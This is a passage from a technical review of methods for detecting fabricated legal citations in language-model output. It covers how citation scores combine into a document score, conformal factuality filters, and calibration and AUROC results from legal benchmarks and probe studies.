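The brief with the doubtful citation scores worst of the three by the mean and the minimum. The long brief scores worst by the product and the expected number, even though none of its citations looks suspicious. The mean for the brief with the doubtful citation is only 0.034 lower than for the brief with twenty good ones, a difference that ordinary noise in the scores could hide.

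The product falls as a brief gets longer, since every extra citation with a score below 1 lowers it. That is correct for judging whether the brief contains any fabrication, because a longer brief has more chances to contain one. The product is less helpful to a clerk who has time to look up only one citation. Looking up the citation scored 0.30 has a 70% chance of exposing a fabrication, compared with 2% for any citation in the long brief.

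The geometric mean removes the penalty, giving 0.92 for the brief with the doubtful citation and 0.98 for the other two. But it describes a typical citation, so it no longer estimates the probability that nothing is fabricated. Braun and colleagues cite a finding by Vashurin and colleagues that several uncertainty scores still depend on length after a correction meant to prevent it. Anyone comparing briefs of different lengths should therefore test whether the document score simply sorts them by length.

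Multiplying the scores also compounds small calibration errors. The product for the long brief should be 0.37 if the true probability for each citation is 0.99, but 0.05 if it is 0.97. An error of one percentage point per citation can therefore make the document score almost three times too high or too low, while the mean would be off by only 0.01.

### When errors come together

Fabrications in the same brief are unlikely to be independent, because they come from the same drafting process. Suppose 90% of lawyers look up every citation and file briefs with no fabrications. The other 10% file unchecked drafts in which 20% of the citations are invented. A reviewing model that can't tell the two groups apart would be perfectly calibrated if it gave every citation a 0.98 probability of being real.

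For a brief with 100 citations, the product of those scores is 0.13. The true probability that the brief contains no fabrications is about 0.90, because 90% of briefs are carefully prepared and an unchecked draft of that length almost certainly contains a fabrication. The expected number of fabrications per brief is 2 whether errors are independent or grouped. Independent errors would put at least one fabrication in most long briefs, whereas grouped errors leave nine out of ten with none and put about twenty in the tenth.

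Dependence between citations also changes what a clerk should do after finding the first fabrication. In this example, one fabricated citation proves that the brief came from the careless group. The probability that any other citation is real falls from 0.98 to 0.80, and the clerk should expect about twenty more fabrications among the remaining 99. A document score that stays the same after the first lookup would not reflect this change.

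Without any information about dependence, the single scores only set limits:

1 − expected number of fabrications ≤ probability that nothing is fabricated ≤ minimum score.

For the brief with twenty citations at 0.98, the probability could be from 0.60 to 0.98. For the brief with the doubtful citation, it could be from 0 to 0.30. The product always falls within these limits, but the true probability can be higher or lower than the product.

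The results from Bouchard and colleagues suggest that errors cluster. In Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, 72% of claims were correct, and the texts in the study had about five claims per sentence. In those biographies, 46% of sentences were entirely correct, compared with the roughly 20% (0.72⁵) expected if errors were independent. The gap is large, though some of it has other causes, since sentences vary in length and the 72% figure leaves out subjective claims.

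Some scores depend on each other logically, and this dependence is easy to correct. If a brief cites *Varghese* five times, at 0.30 each time, multiplying the scores gives 0.002. But all five scores depend on whether the same case exists, so the combined score should be 0.30, and software should count each authority once. The three claims in the sentence about *Varghese* raise the same problem. If the case does not exist, the claims about which court decided it and how that court ruled are also false.

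### Removing claims until the rest is reliable

Removing low-scoring claims can also make a text more accurate. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the lower-scoring half of the claims from Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, accuracy among the remaining claims rose from 72% to about 90%. In a text of 25 claims, that would leave about eleven true claims and one false one, but it would also remove about seven true ones. Average accuracy improves a lot, but a reader still can't tell from it how likely a given text is to be free of errors.

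Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, introduced a way to choose the cutoff so that the remaining text meets a stated error rate. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns almost any score into a decision rule with a known error rate. If α is the error rate that someone will accept, the procedure is:

1. Collect n documents and label every claim in them as true or false.
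2. Score all the claims.
3. For each document, find the lowest cutoff at which all the remaining claims are true. This is just above the score of the highest-scoring false claim.
4. Sort the n cutoffs from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
5. In a new document, remove every claim that scores below that cutoff.

Suppose a legal publisher has 99 briefs with fully checked citations and accepts an error rate of 10%. The position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the publisher uses the 90th cutoff. If that cutoff is 0.93, the filter removes the citation scored 0.30 from the example brief and keeps the nineteen scored 0.98.

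The method guarantees that

P(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 1 − α.

The proof relies on exchangeability: every ordering of the labeled documents and the new one is equally likely. Random draws from the same stream of briefs meet this condition. The new brief's unknown cutoff is then equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the sorted list. It has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th cutoff, in which case the filter removes every fabrication. With this kind of filter, the probability of removing every fabrication can't exceed 1 − α by more than 1/(n + 1), so with 99 briefs it is between 90% and 91%.

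The guarantee holds even if the scores are uncalibrated or random, but better scores let the filter keep more text. With random scores, the filter would have to remove nearly everything.

### What the guarantee covers

The 90% is the probability that a whole filtered document contains no unsupported claim. Rehman and Yeh (2026) stress in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that this is different from the share of claims that are true. Mohri and Hashimoto also derive a version that requires only a chosen share of the remaining claims, such as 90%, to be supported, but they found that this looser requirement gained little.

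The guarantee is also an average over documents and possible calibration sets, so it does not mean that a particular brief has a 90% chance of being sound after filtering. Mohri and Hashimoto used 50 texts per task, half to set the cutoff and half to test it. Across different splits, the share of fully correct texts had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. They expect larger calibration sets to reduce this variation.

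A court can't delete citations from a filing, but it could use the same cutoff to list citations to look up. With a 90% target, at least 90% of briefs would have no fabricated citation outside the list. A drafter could also look up the listed citations instead of deleting them. Bouchard and colleagues warn that filtered text seems more confident but may still contain errors, and that readers no longer see where the model was unsure.

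When errors are rare, the target has to be strict. Suppose only five of the publisher's 99 briefs contain a fabrication. The other 94 need no filtering, so their cutoffs are zero, and so is the 90th cutoff in the sorted list. The filter would remove nothing and still meet its 90% target, because about 95% of the briefs had no fabrications before filtering.

A 99% target would avoid this, but with 99 briefs the cutoff would be the highest score in the list, so one unusual brief would determine it. With 999 briefs, the cutoff would be the tenth highest score. A useful legal filter may therefore need many hundreds of fully checked briefs, because each brief counts only once, however many citations it contains.

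### How much text is left?

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on texts from GPT-4. The best of their scores counted how often a claim appeared in five other samples. Before filtering, about a quarter of the biographies were free of false claims. Removing around half of the claims raised that share to about 80%. For general questions, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points, and for math problems, removing a tenth had a similar effect.

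Later tests were less encouraging. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared three filters on 2,000 medical answers and 2,000 biographies, using three quarters of each set for calibration. The table shows the share of claims each filter kept at three targets.

| Filter | Medical answers, 80% / 90% / 95% target | Biographies, 80% / 90% / 95% target |
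|---|---|---|
| Basic (one cutoff) | 6% / 2% / 1% | 2% / 1% / 1% |
| Conditional (cutoff varies with the text) | 56% / 31% / 18% | 19% / 11% / 6% |
| Product (separate threshold per group) | 71% / 50% / 30% | 43% / 25% / 13% |

The basic filter is Mohri and Hashimoto's method. At an 80% target, it kept about half of the claims in the biographies they tested, but only 2% here. The two tests used different texts, so how much the filter keeps in one set of documents is a poor guide to how much it will keep in another.

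Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) developed the conditional filter in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* to address two weaknesses of the basic filter. The basic filter can be more trustworthy on some topics than others, and it removes many true claims when the scores are imperfect. The conditional filter learns a cutoff that depends on the text, and it can lower the target when meeting it would remove too much.

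When Noh and colleagues allowed a lower target on biographies, the conditional filter kept 26% of the claims, but only 72% of the filtered texts were free of false claims. Their own product filter kept 28% of the claims and met a fixed target of 90%.

The product filter sorts a document's claims from the highest score to the lowest and multiplies the scores, keeping claims as long as the product stays above a threshold set by the conformal procedure. With a threshold of 0.5, it would keep the nineteen good citations in the example brief, whose product is 0.68, and drop the doubtful one, which would lower the product to 0.20. In the long brief, it would keep only 34 of the 100 citations, though all have the same score. The filter therefore brings back the penalty for length, and a list of citations to check would grow quickly with the size of the brief.

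Part of the product filter's advantage came from better scores, which combined the stated confidence of three models. When all three filters used the same scores, the product filter still kept the most. On the medical answers most at risk of false claims, it kept 36% at a 90% target, compared with 22% for the conditional filter and 1% for the basic one. Older GPT models, not the three scoring models, had written the answers, so a court could use this kind of score too.

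The product filter's guarantee holds even if errors are not independent, because the calibration step corrects the threshold whatever the pattern of errors. Noh and colleagues assume independence only to calculate how much text an ideal filter could keep. They also tried giving the scoring models all the claims in an answer at once. At a 90% target, the filter then kept 38% to 52% of the claims, depending on the risk group, compared with 41% to 52% when the models scored each claim alone. Scoring claims together therefore made little difference on medical answers, but this does not show that the errors were independent.

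### When most answers come back empty

An empty text contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. Rehman and Yeh tested the basic filter on systems that search for documents in several steps before answering, using Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini on three sets of general questions. Without filtering, 56% to 76% of the answers were fully supported. At a 95% target, the share rose to between 95.8% and 97.2%, but the filter kept only 4% to 31% of the claims. In the worst of the six combinations of model and question set, fewer than 10% of the answers had any text left.

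The filter met its target there mostly by returning empty answers, and the few answers that kept some text were not especially reliable. After filtering, between 2.8% and 4.2% of all answers contained an unsupported claim. An empty answer can't contain one, so if 9.7% of the answers had any text left, between 29% and 43% of those contained an unsupported claim. That is no clear improvement on the 24% to 44% of answers that contained one before filtering.

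The small calibration sets partly explain the severe filtering. Each set had 30 questions, and at a 95% target the cutoff's position in the sorted list is 31 × 0.95 = 29.45, rounded up to 30. The cutoff was therefore the highest of the 30 values, so a single bad answer determined how much the filter removed from all the others.

In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose reporting how often any text remains after filtering and how often the remaining text is fully correct. They also measure whether it still contains enough information to answer the question. A filtered brief would need a similar test, because removing the only authority for a point can leave an argument that is accurate but useless.

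The basic filter also doesn't account for connections between claims. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025), which extends the method to reasoning, describes the original score as independent because it is based on the truth of each claim separately. In a brief, such a filter could remove the sentence that states a court's holding and keep the next one, which applies that holding to the client's case.

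### When new documents differ from the labeled ones

Exchangeability fails if the new documents come from a different source. Chen and colleagues set cutoffs on text from GPT-4 and applied them to text from smaller open models. The share of fully correct texts could fall below the target, especially when the target was strict, and most clearly on math problems.

Plausible false claims caused even larger failures. When Chen and colleagues replaced 10% to 50% of the true claims in the test texts with convincing false ones, the share of fully correct texts dropped sharply. Adding enough false claims to the calibration texts restored the guarantee, but many more texts were then left empty because the scores could not separate the planted claims from true ones. An invented case with a realistic name and a correctly formatted citation poses the same problem.

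Even without such a change, a conformal guarantee, like calibration, can hold on average but fail for a particular group of documents. In Noh and colleagues' medical test, which set an 80% target, the basic filter left 84% of the low-risk answers free of false claims, but only 73% of the high-risk ones. Setting a separate threshold for each group brought both close to 80%.

Reweighting the calibration set can help when its difference from the test set is measurable. Noh and colleagues deliberately calibrated their filter on easier medical answers and tested it on harder ones. The target was for 90% of filtered answers to be free of false claims, but only 82% to 88% were, depending on which of three risk groups they belonged to. They then trained a classifier to tell the two sets apart by prompt length, answer length and the consistency of repeated samples, and gave more weight to calibration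 answers that resembled the test set. The share rose to between 89% and 94%, but in the medium-risk group the filter kept only 27% of the claims, down from 55%.

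## Does confidence track correctness on legal questions?

On legal questions, language models are usually more confident than their accuracy justifies. It is harder to say whether they are less confident when they are wrong than when they are right, because most legal studies report calibration or count confident errors, and very few report AUROC or any other measure of discrimination.

### Ten answers about random federal cases

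In an early test, reported in *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) put more than 800,000 queries to models from 2023. They drew 5,000 random cases each from the Supreme Court, the federal appeals courts and the federal trial courts. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 who wrote each opinion, where it was published, whether it affirmed the decision below, and similar questions with known answers. GPT-4 gave false answers 58% of the time and Llama 2 88% of the time.

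The researchers estimated confidence by repeated sampling. For each question, they recorded the model's answer with randomness turned off, then collected ten more answers with it turned on. The confidence score was the share of the ten that matched the first answer.

| Model | ECE | ECE after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 0.057 | 0.049 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.099 | 0.051 |
| GPT-4 | 0.190 | 0.033 |
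| Llama 2 | 0.421 | 0.035 |

All four models were overconfident. GPT-4 made the fewest errors, but it was less well calibrated than PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, so its wrong answers were more likely to mislead someone who relied on consistency.

Models can be severely overconfident about who wrote an opinion. Llama 2 named the wrong judge for 99.1% of appeals court opinions, with an ECE of 0.583. Since the error was all overconfidence, its average confidence must have been about 59%, so around six of the ten samples typically repeated the first answer even though it was almost always wrong. On Supreme Court cases, Llama 2 named Justice Story far too often, and PaLM 2 did the same with Justice McLean. Asking repeatedly who wrote an opinion is therefore a risky way to test whether a case is real.

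A low ECE could be just as uninformative. When PaLM 2 was given the name of an appeals court case and asked for its citation, it was wrong virtually every time, yet its ECE was 0.004. Its samples almost never agreed with its first answer, so its confidence was near zero, which matched its accuracy. But with almost no correct answers, the result can't show whether its confidence would have been higher for a correct citation. PaLM 2's low pooled ECE comes partly from questions like this one.

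Rescaling reduced every model's ECE, but Llama 2's improvement is misleading. Its ECE fell because the adjustment moved all its scores below 0.3, and the model is nearly always wrong. The adjustment didn't improve how the scores rank correct answers against wrong ones. Dahl and colleagues report no AUROC, so their calibration results don't show whether the scores could identify the wrong answers.

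The researchers also did not measure calibration for the questions closest to misrepresented authority, which ask for a case's central holding. Databases don't record central holdings, so the researchers asked each model twice and had GPT-4 look for contradictions between the two answers. GPT-4's own answers contradicted each other for 60 of 100 Supreme Court cases and 83 of 100 appeals court cases. At least one answer in each contradictory pair must be wrong, and both answers may be wrong even when they agree.

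### Could the models recognize invented cases?

Dahl and colleagues also asked the models whether cases existed. In the main experiment every case was real, so always answering yes would have earned a perfect score. In a second test they invented cases with plausible names and citations, such as *SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong*, 656 F.3d 262.

The table shows the results for appeals courts when the prompt contained only the question. A yes-or-no answer is a very coarse stated confidence. Its AUROC is the average of the share of real cases that the model affirmed and the share of invented cases that it rejected. The last column gives this AUROC, calculated from the published rates.

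| Model | Real cases denied | Invented cases affirmed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.3% | 79.9% | 0.60 |
| PaLM 2 | 2.5% | 67.4% | 0.65 |
| GPT-4 | 23.7% | 3.4% | 0.86 |
| Llama 2 | 15.7% | 0% | 0.92 |

GPT-3.5 answered yes almost every time it was asked whether a case existed. It did even worse on trial court cases, affirming 99.9% of the real ones and 96.8% of the invented ones. A lawyer who asked it to confirm a citation would have learned almost nothing from the answer, which fits what happened to Schwartz in *Mata*.

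With this prompt, GPT-4 affirmed the existence of 76% of the real appeals cases and Llama 2 affirmed 84%. These figures don't support the researchers' conclusion that the two models have the opposite bias and simply prefer to deny that any case exists. That description does fit Llama 2 under a different prompt, which put three worked examples before the question. With that prompt, Llama 2 denied every real case at all three levels. The researchers did not test that prompt on invented cases.

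I am cautious about the high AUROCs in the last two rows. Llama 2's answers about judges show that it had learned very little about these cases, so it may have been responding to the style of the invented names. The real appeals cases went back to 1895, whereas the invented name "SolarFlare Technologies" sounds modern. Cases that a language model invents while drafting may also be harder for a model to detect than cases that a researcher invents. Even with these favorable test cases, GPT-4 would have wrongly denied the existence of about five of the twenty real cases cited in a typical brief.

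### Stated confidence in citations to statutes

*Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (Alrajeh, July 2026) used a much smaller test to measure models' stated confidence in citations. Alrajeh wrote 120 questions, half about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and half about its Saudi counterpart. Some asked which article governs a subject, some suggested an article and asked whether it was the right one, and some asked for a provision that does not exist. Each question had an English and an Arabic version, and models could always answer that no such article existed or that they were unsure.

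The three models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron-3-Super-120B, all available for free. They are far from the strongest models of 2026, and Alrajeh turned off Gemini's thinking mode to make conditions more alike. Limits on free use ended the test after 372 of 720 planned responses, only 55 of them from Gemini. Alrajeh ran the questions in random order, so the missing responses should widen the margins of error without biasing the results toward one law.

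When asked only which article governs a subject, the models were right 94% to 100% of the time on the GDPR. On the Saudi law, they were right 7% to 40% of the time and cited a wrong article in 60% to 77% of responses. Asking in Arabic or English made no consistent difference. The models probably did better on the GDPR because it appears much more often on the web.

The models' confidence barely reflected this gap. Across all question types, their average stated confidence was 0.91 for the 90 fabricated citations and 0.95 for correct responses. Of the fabrications, 91.1% had a confidence of at least 0.8. A rule that sent everything below 0.8 to a person would therefore have caught 8 fabrications and missed 82, a recall of about 9%. Its precision is unknown, because Alrajeh does not report how many correct responses also scored below 0.8.

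A higher threshold would catch more fabricated citations, but it would soon flag many correct ones too, because the averages for the two are so close. Alrajeh concludes that no threshold could separate them without rejecting most correct answers. That seems likely, though the paper gives neither an AUROC nor the full distribution of scores. The average for all incorrect responses was lower, at 0.84, but these include refusals to answer questions that had an answer, so comparing 0.95 with 0.84 would overstate how useful confidence was for finding fabrications.

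Checking every response about the Saudi law, regardless of confidence, would have worked far better. Of the 90 fabrications, 82 concerned that law, so this rule would have caught 91% of them by checking about half of the responses. Nobody would have known the rule in advance, but a firm could discover such a pattern by testing a model on a sample from each jurisdiction. It would need the same kind of sample to calibrate a confidence score.

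Alrajeh counts a citation as fabricated if it gives the wrong article, even if that article exists, and the models mostly cited article numbers that exist in the Saudi law. In 40% of the wrong citations on answerable Saudi questions, the cited article was within three of the right one. The models also repeated certain wrong articles, as happens with judges. They wrongly cited Article 13, on the duty to inform people, 12 times, and Article 7, on consent, 10 times. Many of these errors are therefore closer to misrepresented authority than to an invented case. A check that the article exists would pass them, so a lookup would have to compare the article's subject with the claim.

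### Confident verdicts on Indian contract law

Widely used chatbots have also made confident legal errors, though the evidence concerns verdicts, not citations. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested ChatGPT running GPT-5.2, Meta AI through WhatsApp, and the search engine Perplexity in early 2026. Each system received 60 contract disputes under Indian law, based on real cases with names, dates and places removed. For each dispute, it had to give a verdict, the supporting statute and a confidence from 1 to 10.

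The researchers counted how often each system gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of 9 or 10. ChatGPT did so in 4 of the 60 cases (6.7%), Perplexity in 9 (15.0%) and Meta AI in 19 (31.7%). Perplexity made these errors even though it searches the web before it answers.

Accuracy was lowest on ten cases about a 2018 amendment to Indian law that made courts more likely to order a party to perform a contract. ChatGPT got seven of these right, Perplexity six and Meta AI five. John and colleagues suggest that the many older judgments in the training data outweighed the newer rule, but they could not test this because they had no access to the models' training data or activations. Part of the law was also unsettled, since India's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 on whether the amendment applies to earlier contracts, then recalled the ruling in late 2024.

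The measure can't show whether confidence separated right from wrong verdicts, because it leaves out how many correct verdicts also received a 9 or 10. The prompt's instructions to act as a senior jurist equivalent to a Supreme Court judge and to reach a definite conclusion may also have raised the systems' confidence.

### Asking for citations without a database

*LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) comes closer to what a lawyer does when drafting, although it collects no confidence scores. It tested 21 models without search on 23,646 items built from 1,000 American court opinions of the past decade. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and many smaller open models.

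The hardest tasks began with a client's situation. In one example, police in New Jersey searched a car without a warrant, and the passenger's lawyer wants precedents showing that the search was unlawful. The researchers compared the model's citations with those in the court opinion behind the scenario. They used the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R), multiplied by 100.

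Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, with 6.80 when it started from scratch and 6.35 when the prompt already listed some of the opinion's citations. SaulLM-54B, a legal model, scored only 3.77 and 4.06 in the same two conditions.

To describe what models do when they fail, the researchers defined a Misleading Answer Rate:

MAR = low-scoring responses that name a case or citation ÷ all low-scoring responses.

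A response is low-scoring if it gets 40 points or fewer out of 100. The rate covers the two citation tasks and a third task, identifying a case from an anonymous description. It was above 94% for 20 of the 21 models and 89.24% for GPT-5-mini. When models could not give the expected authorities, they almost always named others instead of declining to answer.

An answer can count as misleading without containing any invented cases, so the 94% rate is not the share of answers with fabrications. There may be dozens of sound precedents on car searches in New Jersey, and a court cites only some of them. Naming a real, relevant case that the court left out counts against the model, and an incomplete list can too. If the opinion cites twenty cases and the model names five of them and no others, precision is 1 and recall is 0.25. The F1 score is then exactly 40, and the response counts as misleading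 even though every citation in it is right.

Chen and colleagues recognized the problem and had human reviewers examine a sample of the citations that did not match. The reviewers sorted them into four groups: authorities that don't exist or that nobody could verify, wrong citations to real authorities, real authorities that don't answer the question, and real authorities that may be relevant but that the court did not cite. The paper does not report how many fell into each group, so we can't tell how much of the rate is fabrication.

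Models scored much higher on the other tasks, which involved checking a citation. The researchers infer that verifying an authority is easier than producing one, but their scoring weakens this conclusion. In the test of citation errors, a model that always reported an error and never corrected it would get 40 points. A model that approved every citation would get 100 points on the sound ones and 20 on the faulty ones, or 60 overall if half were sound. Only one of the 21 models, SaulLM-54B, scored above 60, with 75.59.

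In a similar test, models judged whether a lawyer could cite a given case for a legal principle, and the best model scored 96. In the paper's example, however, the paragraph begins by naming the correct case and then poses a question about a different one, so a model could notice the mismatch without knowing anything about either case. Finding misrepresented authority in a real brief is much harder because the text would not name the right case alongside the wrong one.

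### When models decline to answer

Declining to answer is a crude way for a model to express low confidence, since it gives two levels rather than a numerical score. Like any other confidence score, it is useful for triage only if models decline more often when their answer would have been wrong.

GPT-4 showed some of this ability in 2023. Dahl and colleagues gave it a case name, with three worked examples in the prompt, and asked for the citation. The table shows the results. The last column is what remains after subtracting the rates they reported for false answers and refusals.

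| Court | Wrong | Declined | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court | 68.9% | 17.5% | 13.6% |
| Appeals courts | 46.8% | 52.7% | 0.5% |
| Trial courts | 27.0% | 72.9% | 0.1% |

GPT-4 declined to answer most often for the trial courts, where it was least accurate. Declining prevented many false citations, but nearly all of the answers it still gave were wrong, so a definite answer about those courts was not a sign of a correct one.

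How often GPT-4 declined to answer also depended on the prompt. When asked for a word-for-word quotation from an appeals court opinion, it declined 99.9% of the time if the prompt contained only the question. When the prompt also included three examples of other quotations, it declined 36.3% of the time and gave a false quotation the other 63.7%. The examples provided little information about the opinion, but they made an answer seem expected. A drafting prompt that includes a well-cited sample brief could have a similar effect.

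Models also gave confident answers to questions with a false premise. When Dahl and colleagues asked for the year in which a Supreme Court case was overruled, GPT-4 gave a year for 53.1% of cases that the Court had never overruled. In Alrajeh's test, the models recognized that no suitable article existed in 89% of such questions about the GDPR, but in only 50% of those about the Saudi law, which they knew less well. A checker needs models to decline more often on the less familiar law.

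The standard *LegalCiteBench* prompt told models to act as legal research experts and list the relevant authorities directly, which gives them little encouragement to decline when they don't have the answer. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues added an instruction not to guess and to say when a citation could not be verified. They ran both versions on all 9,798 questions from the two citation tasks.

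| Model | MAR, standard prompt | MAR, invited to decline | Declined when invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 89.8% | 69.9% | 30.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100.0% | 62.7% | 37.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 100.0% | 98.3% | 1.7% |

The instruction made Llama and Qwen decline much more often and hardly affected Mistral, but none of the three produced more correct citations. With either prompt, at most 0.1% of responses were correct, so almost every refusal avoided a low-scoring answer. A model that declined at random would have looked just as good, so the experiment can't show whether these models declined on the right questions. The judge model was different from the one in the main test, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

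*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a broader benchmark that covers more capable models. It tested 36 models on 6,000 difficult factual questions in six fields, including law. The models had no search tool and were told in the prompt that declining was better than answering wrongly. Each right answer adds a point, each wrong answer deducts one, and declining leaves the score unchanged, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5 in Kalai and colleagues' scheme. Only three models scored above zero.

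The published results give the split below, with figures rounded to whole percentages. The last column leaves out partly correct answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Right, as a share of right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 54% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 44% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 42% |

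Claude 4.5 Haiku made the fewest errors because it declined to answer so often, but most of the answers it gave were wrong. Claude 4.1 Opus showed slightly less knowledge than GPT-5 on this test but was better at choosing when to answer. How often a model declines is therefore a poor guide to how reliable its remaining answers are.

Some of the legal questions resemble requests for a citation. One asks which 2020 case of the Privy Council, the final court of appeal for several Commonwealth countries, dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law. The percentages above combine all six fields, and models from three companies ranked first in different fields, so the overall ranking may not hold for law. All four models in the table are also more than a year old. The Thai statute tests of late 2026 suggest that the best current models invent far fewer citations, but a low fabrication rate doesn't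 show whether the few remaining errors come with low confidence.

### Internal signals in legal decisions

Santra, Datta and Ghosh (2026), in *Peeking Inside LLMs*, report AUROCs for a confidence method on legal text. They had three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters predict the outcomes of court cases. In one task, the models read a case before the Supreme Court of India and predicted whether the court would accept or reject the appeal. In the other, they read a case from the European Court of Human Rights and predicted whether the court would find a violation. The models were right 54% to 61% of the time, little better than a coin toss.

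The researchers then trained a small neural network to predict whether an answer was correct, using the model's activations at the first word of the answer. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.95, depending on the model, task and layers, and was above 0.85 in most combinations. The best results usually came from the last few layers.

Using these scores to withhold doubtful answers raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the Indian cases from 55% to 85%, but the system then answered only 43% of the cases. It withheld 85% of the wrong answers and 34% of the right ones. Reversing the doubtful answers instead, from "accept" to "reject" or vice versa, gave 75% accuracy on all the cases.

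That second result makes me doubt that the network was mainly detecting the model's uncertainty. Its training labels came from the real outcomes of thousands of cases. If a model answers "accept" most of the time, judging whether it is correct amounts to predicting the outcome, and the network could learn to do that from how the activations represent the case. This is useful for predicting judgments, which have only two possible outcomes. But a wrong citation has no opposite that software could substitute, and whether *Varghese* exists can't be inferred from facts in the prompt.

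The AUROCs may also be too optimistic for new cases. Santra and colleagues measured them on a held-out fifth of the training data, while the accuracy figures come from a separate test set with a different mix of outcomes. Catching 85% of wrong answers meant losing 34% of right ones. An AUROC of 0.95 would normally allow a better trade-off, so the network probably ranked the test cases less well.

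The cutoff was also unreliable. For Qwen2.5-7B, a detector that used the middle layers caught 6% of the errors on the Indian cases. A detector of the same design, trained on the European cases, caught 79% of the errors there but withheld 57% of the right answers. A firm adopting such a detector would need to set the cutoff using its own documents.

### Questions about contracts

Checking answers about a contract is a different problem because the evidence is in the document. For the doctoral thesis *Detecting and Understanding Hallucinations in Legal Language Models*, Dang (2025) turned a collection of commercial contracts into questions about their terms. Dang's detector combines semantic entropy, attention patterns (which show what parts of the text the model draws on) and other internal activations. It is designed to work from a single answer, without outside references.

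Dang got wrong answers by asking the models about contracts without showing them the text. This easily produces fabrications, because a model that hasn't seen a contract can only guess its terms. But if the sound answers come from prompts that include the contract and the fabricated ones from prompts that don't, a detector can do well just by recognizing whether a contract is present. Lawyers usually give the model the contract, and the harder errors are misreadings of a clause it was given.

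Several tables in the thesis are captioned as fictional, hypothetical or fabricated data, so I would not rely on its performance figures without a replication. Even a sound result would transfer poorly to citations, because a reviewer can answer a question about a termination clause by reading the contract but can't tell whether a cited case exists by reading the brief. Checking whether a brief misrepresents a cited case is closer to contract review, provided that the reviewing model has the opinion to read.

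### Combinations that remain untested

The table brings together the legal evidence on each confidence method, including the probe studies on citations and other specific facts.

| Question | Stated confidence | Repeated sampling | Token probability or P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the cited case exist? | Yes-or-no answers from 2023 models | ECE from 2023 models, real cases only | No legal test | AUROC for one 8-billion-parameter model, with law, computer science and medicine combined |
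| Is this the right citation or article? | Three free models, no AUROC | ECE from 2023 models | No legal test | No test on law alone |
| Does the source support the claim? | No test on case law | Contradictions only, without correct answers | No legal test | No legal test |
| What will or should the court decide? | Three chatbots, 60 cases, no AUROC | No legal test | No legal test | AUROC for three small models |

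None of these studies measured how well a numerical confidence score from one of the strongest models of late 2026 ranks real American citations above fabricated ones. The strongest model whose stated confidence they recorded was probably GPT-5.2, which was tested on verdicts in 60 Indian contract cases. Evidence is especially lacking for misrepresented authority, for which no method has a reported AUROC on case law.

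The studies also didn't test models on documents like those courts receive. They asked models separate questions or had them answer from a case file, whereas a filing contains many citations within an argument that someone may have edited. None scored whole briefs or compared confidence before and after a lawyer revised a draft. Perplexity was the only system built around search, and its 60 verdicts don't show whether confidence falls when a search fails to find a case.

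To fill the main gap, researchers would need a set of citations that current models wrote while drafting, each labeled by looking it up. They would then compare several confidence methods on the same citations and report AUROC separately for each type of court, so that a method could not score well merely by giving low confidence to citations from obscure courts. The number of citations to label would depend on how often the model fabricates. Collecting 100 fabricated citations would require about 1,500 citations at GPT-5.1's fabrication rate of 6.57%, and more than 8,000 at GPT-4o's lowest rate of 1.23%.

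## Can a reviewing model or a database lookup find fabrications better?

A database lookup is better than a reviewing model at finding citations to cases that don't exist, if the database covers the relevant courts. Once the lookup has found a case, a reviewing model is more useful for judging whether the opinion says what the document claims. The best checkers use both, and many of their remaining mistakes come from gaps in the database or from passages that discuss the right subject without supporting the claim.

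### How a check works

A full check of one citation has five steps:

1. Extract the case name, the reporter citation, the pinpoint page, any quotation and the proposition, meaning the claim that the case should support.
2. Look up the reporter citation in a database.
3. Compare the case name in the database with the name in the document.
4. Open the opinion and search for the quotation, on the cited page if the database has page numbers.
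5. Judge whether the opinion supports the proposition.

One filing misquoted a real case, *Chambers v. NASCO*. That citation would pass the lookup and the name comparison but fail the search for the quotation. Ordinary software can do most of the work in these three checks, but a person or a model has to read the opinion to judge whether it supports the proposition it is cited for.

In such a check, a confidence score should express how strong the evidence is, regardless of how certain the author was. Finding the opinion under the right name at the right citation is very strong evidence that the case exists. A mention on another website is weaker evidence, and an empty search result can be almost worthless.

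Liu and colleagues tested an agent, a model that chooses its own searches. It can look up citations in CourtListener, search CourtListener and the web by keyword, and search inside opinions it has opened. After every action, it updates a written list that marks each citation, quotation and holding as correct, hallucinated or pending. In one test, CourtListener had no entry for *Evans*, 1996 WL 451054. The agent left the citation pending and searched the web, where it found a document in a University of Michigan archive with the same number and the plaintiff's name. It then marked the case as real but left the cited pages pending.

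### Planted errors in real briefs

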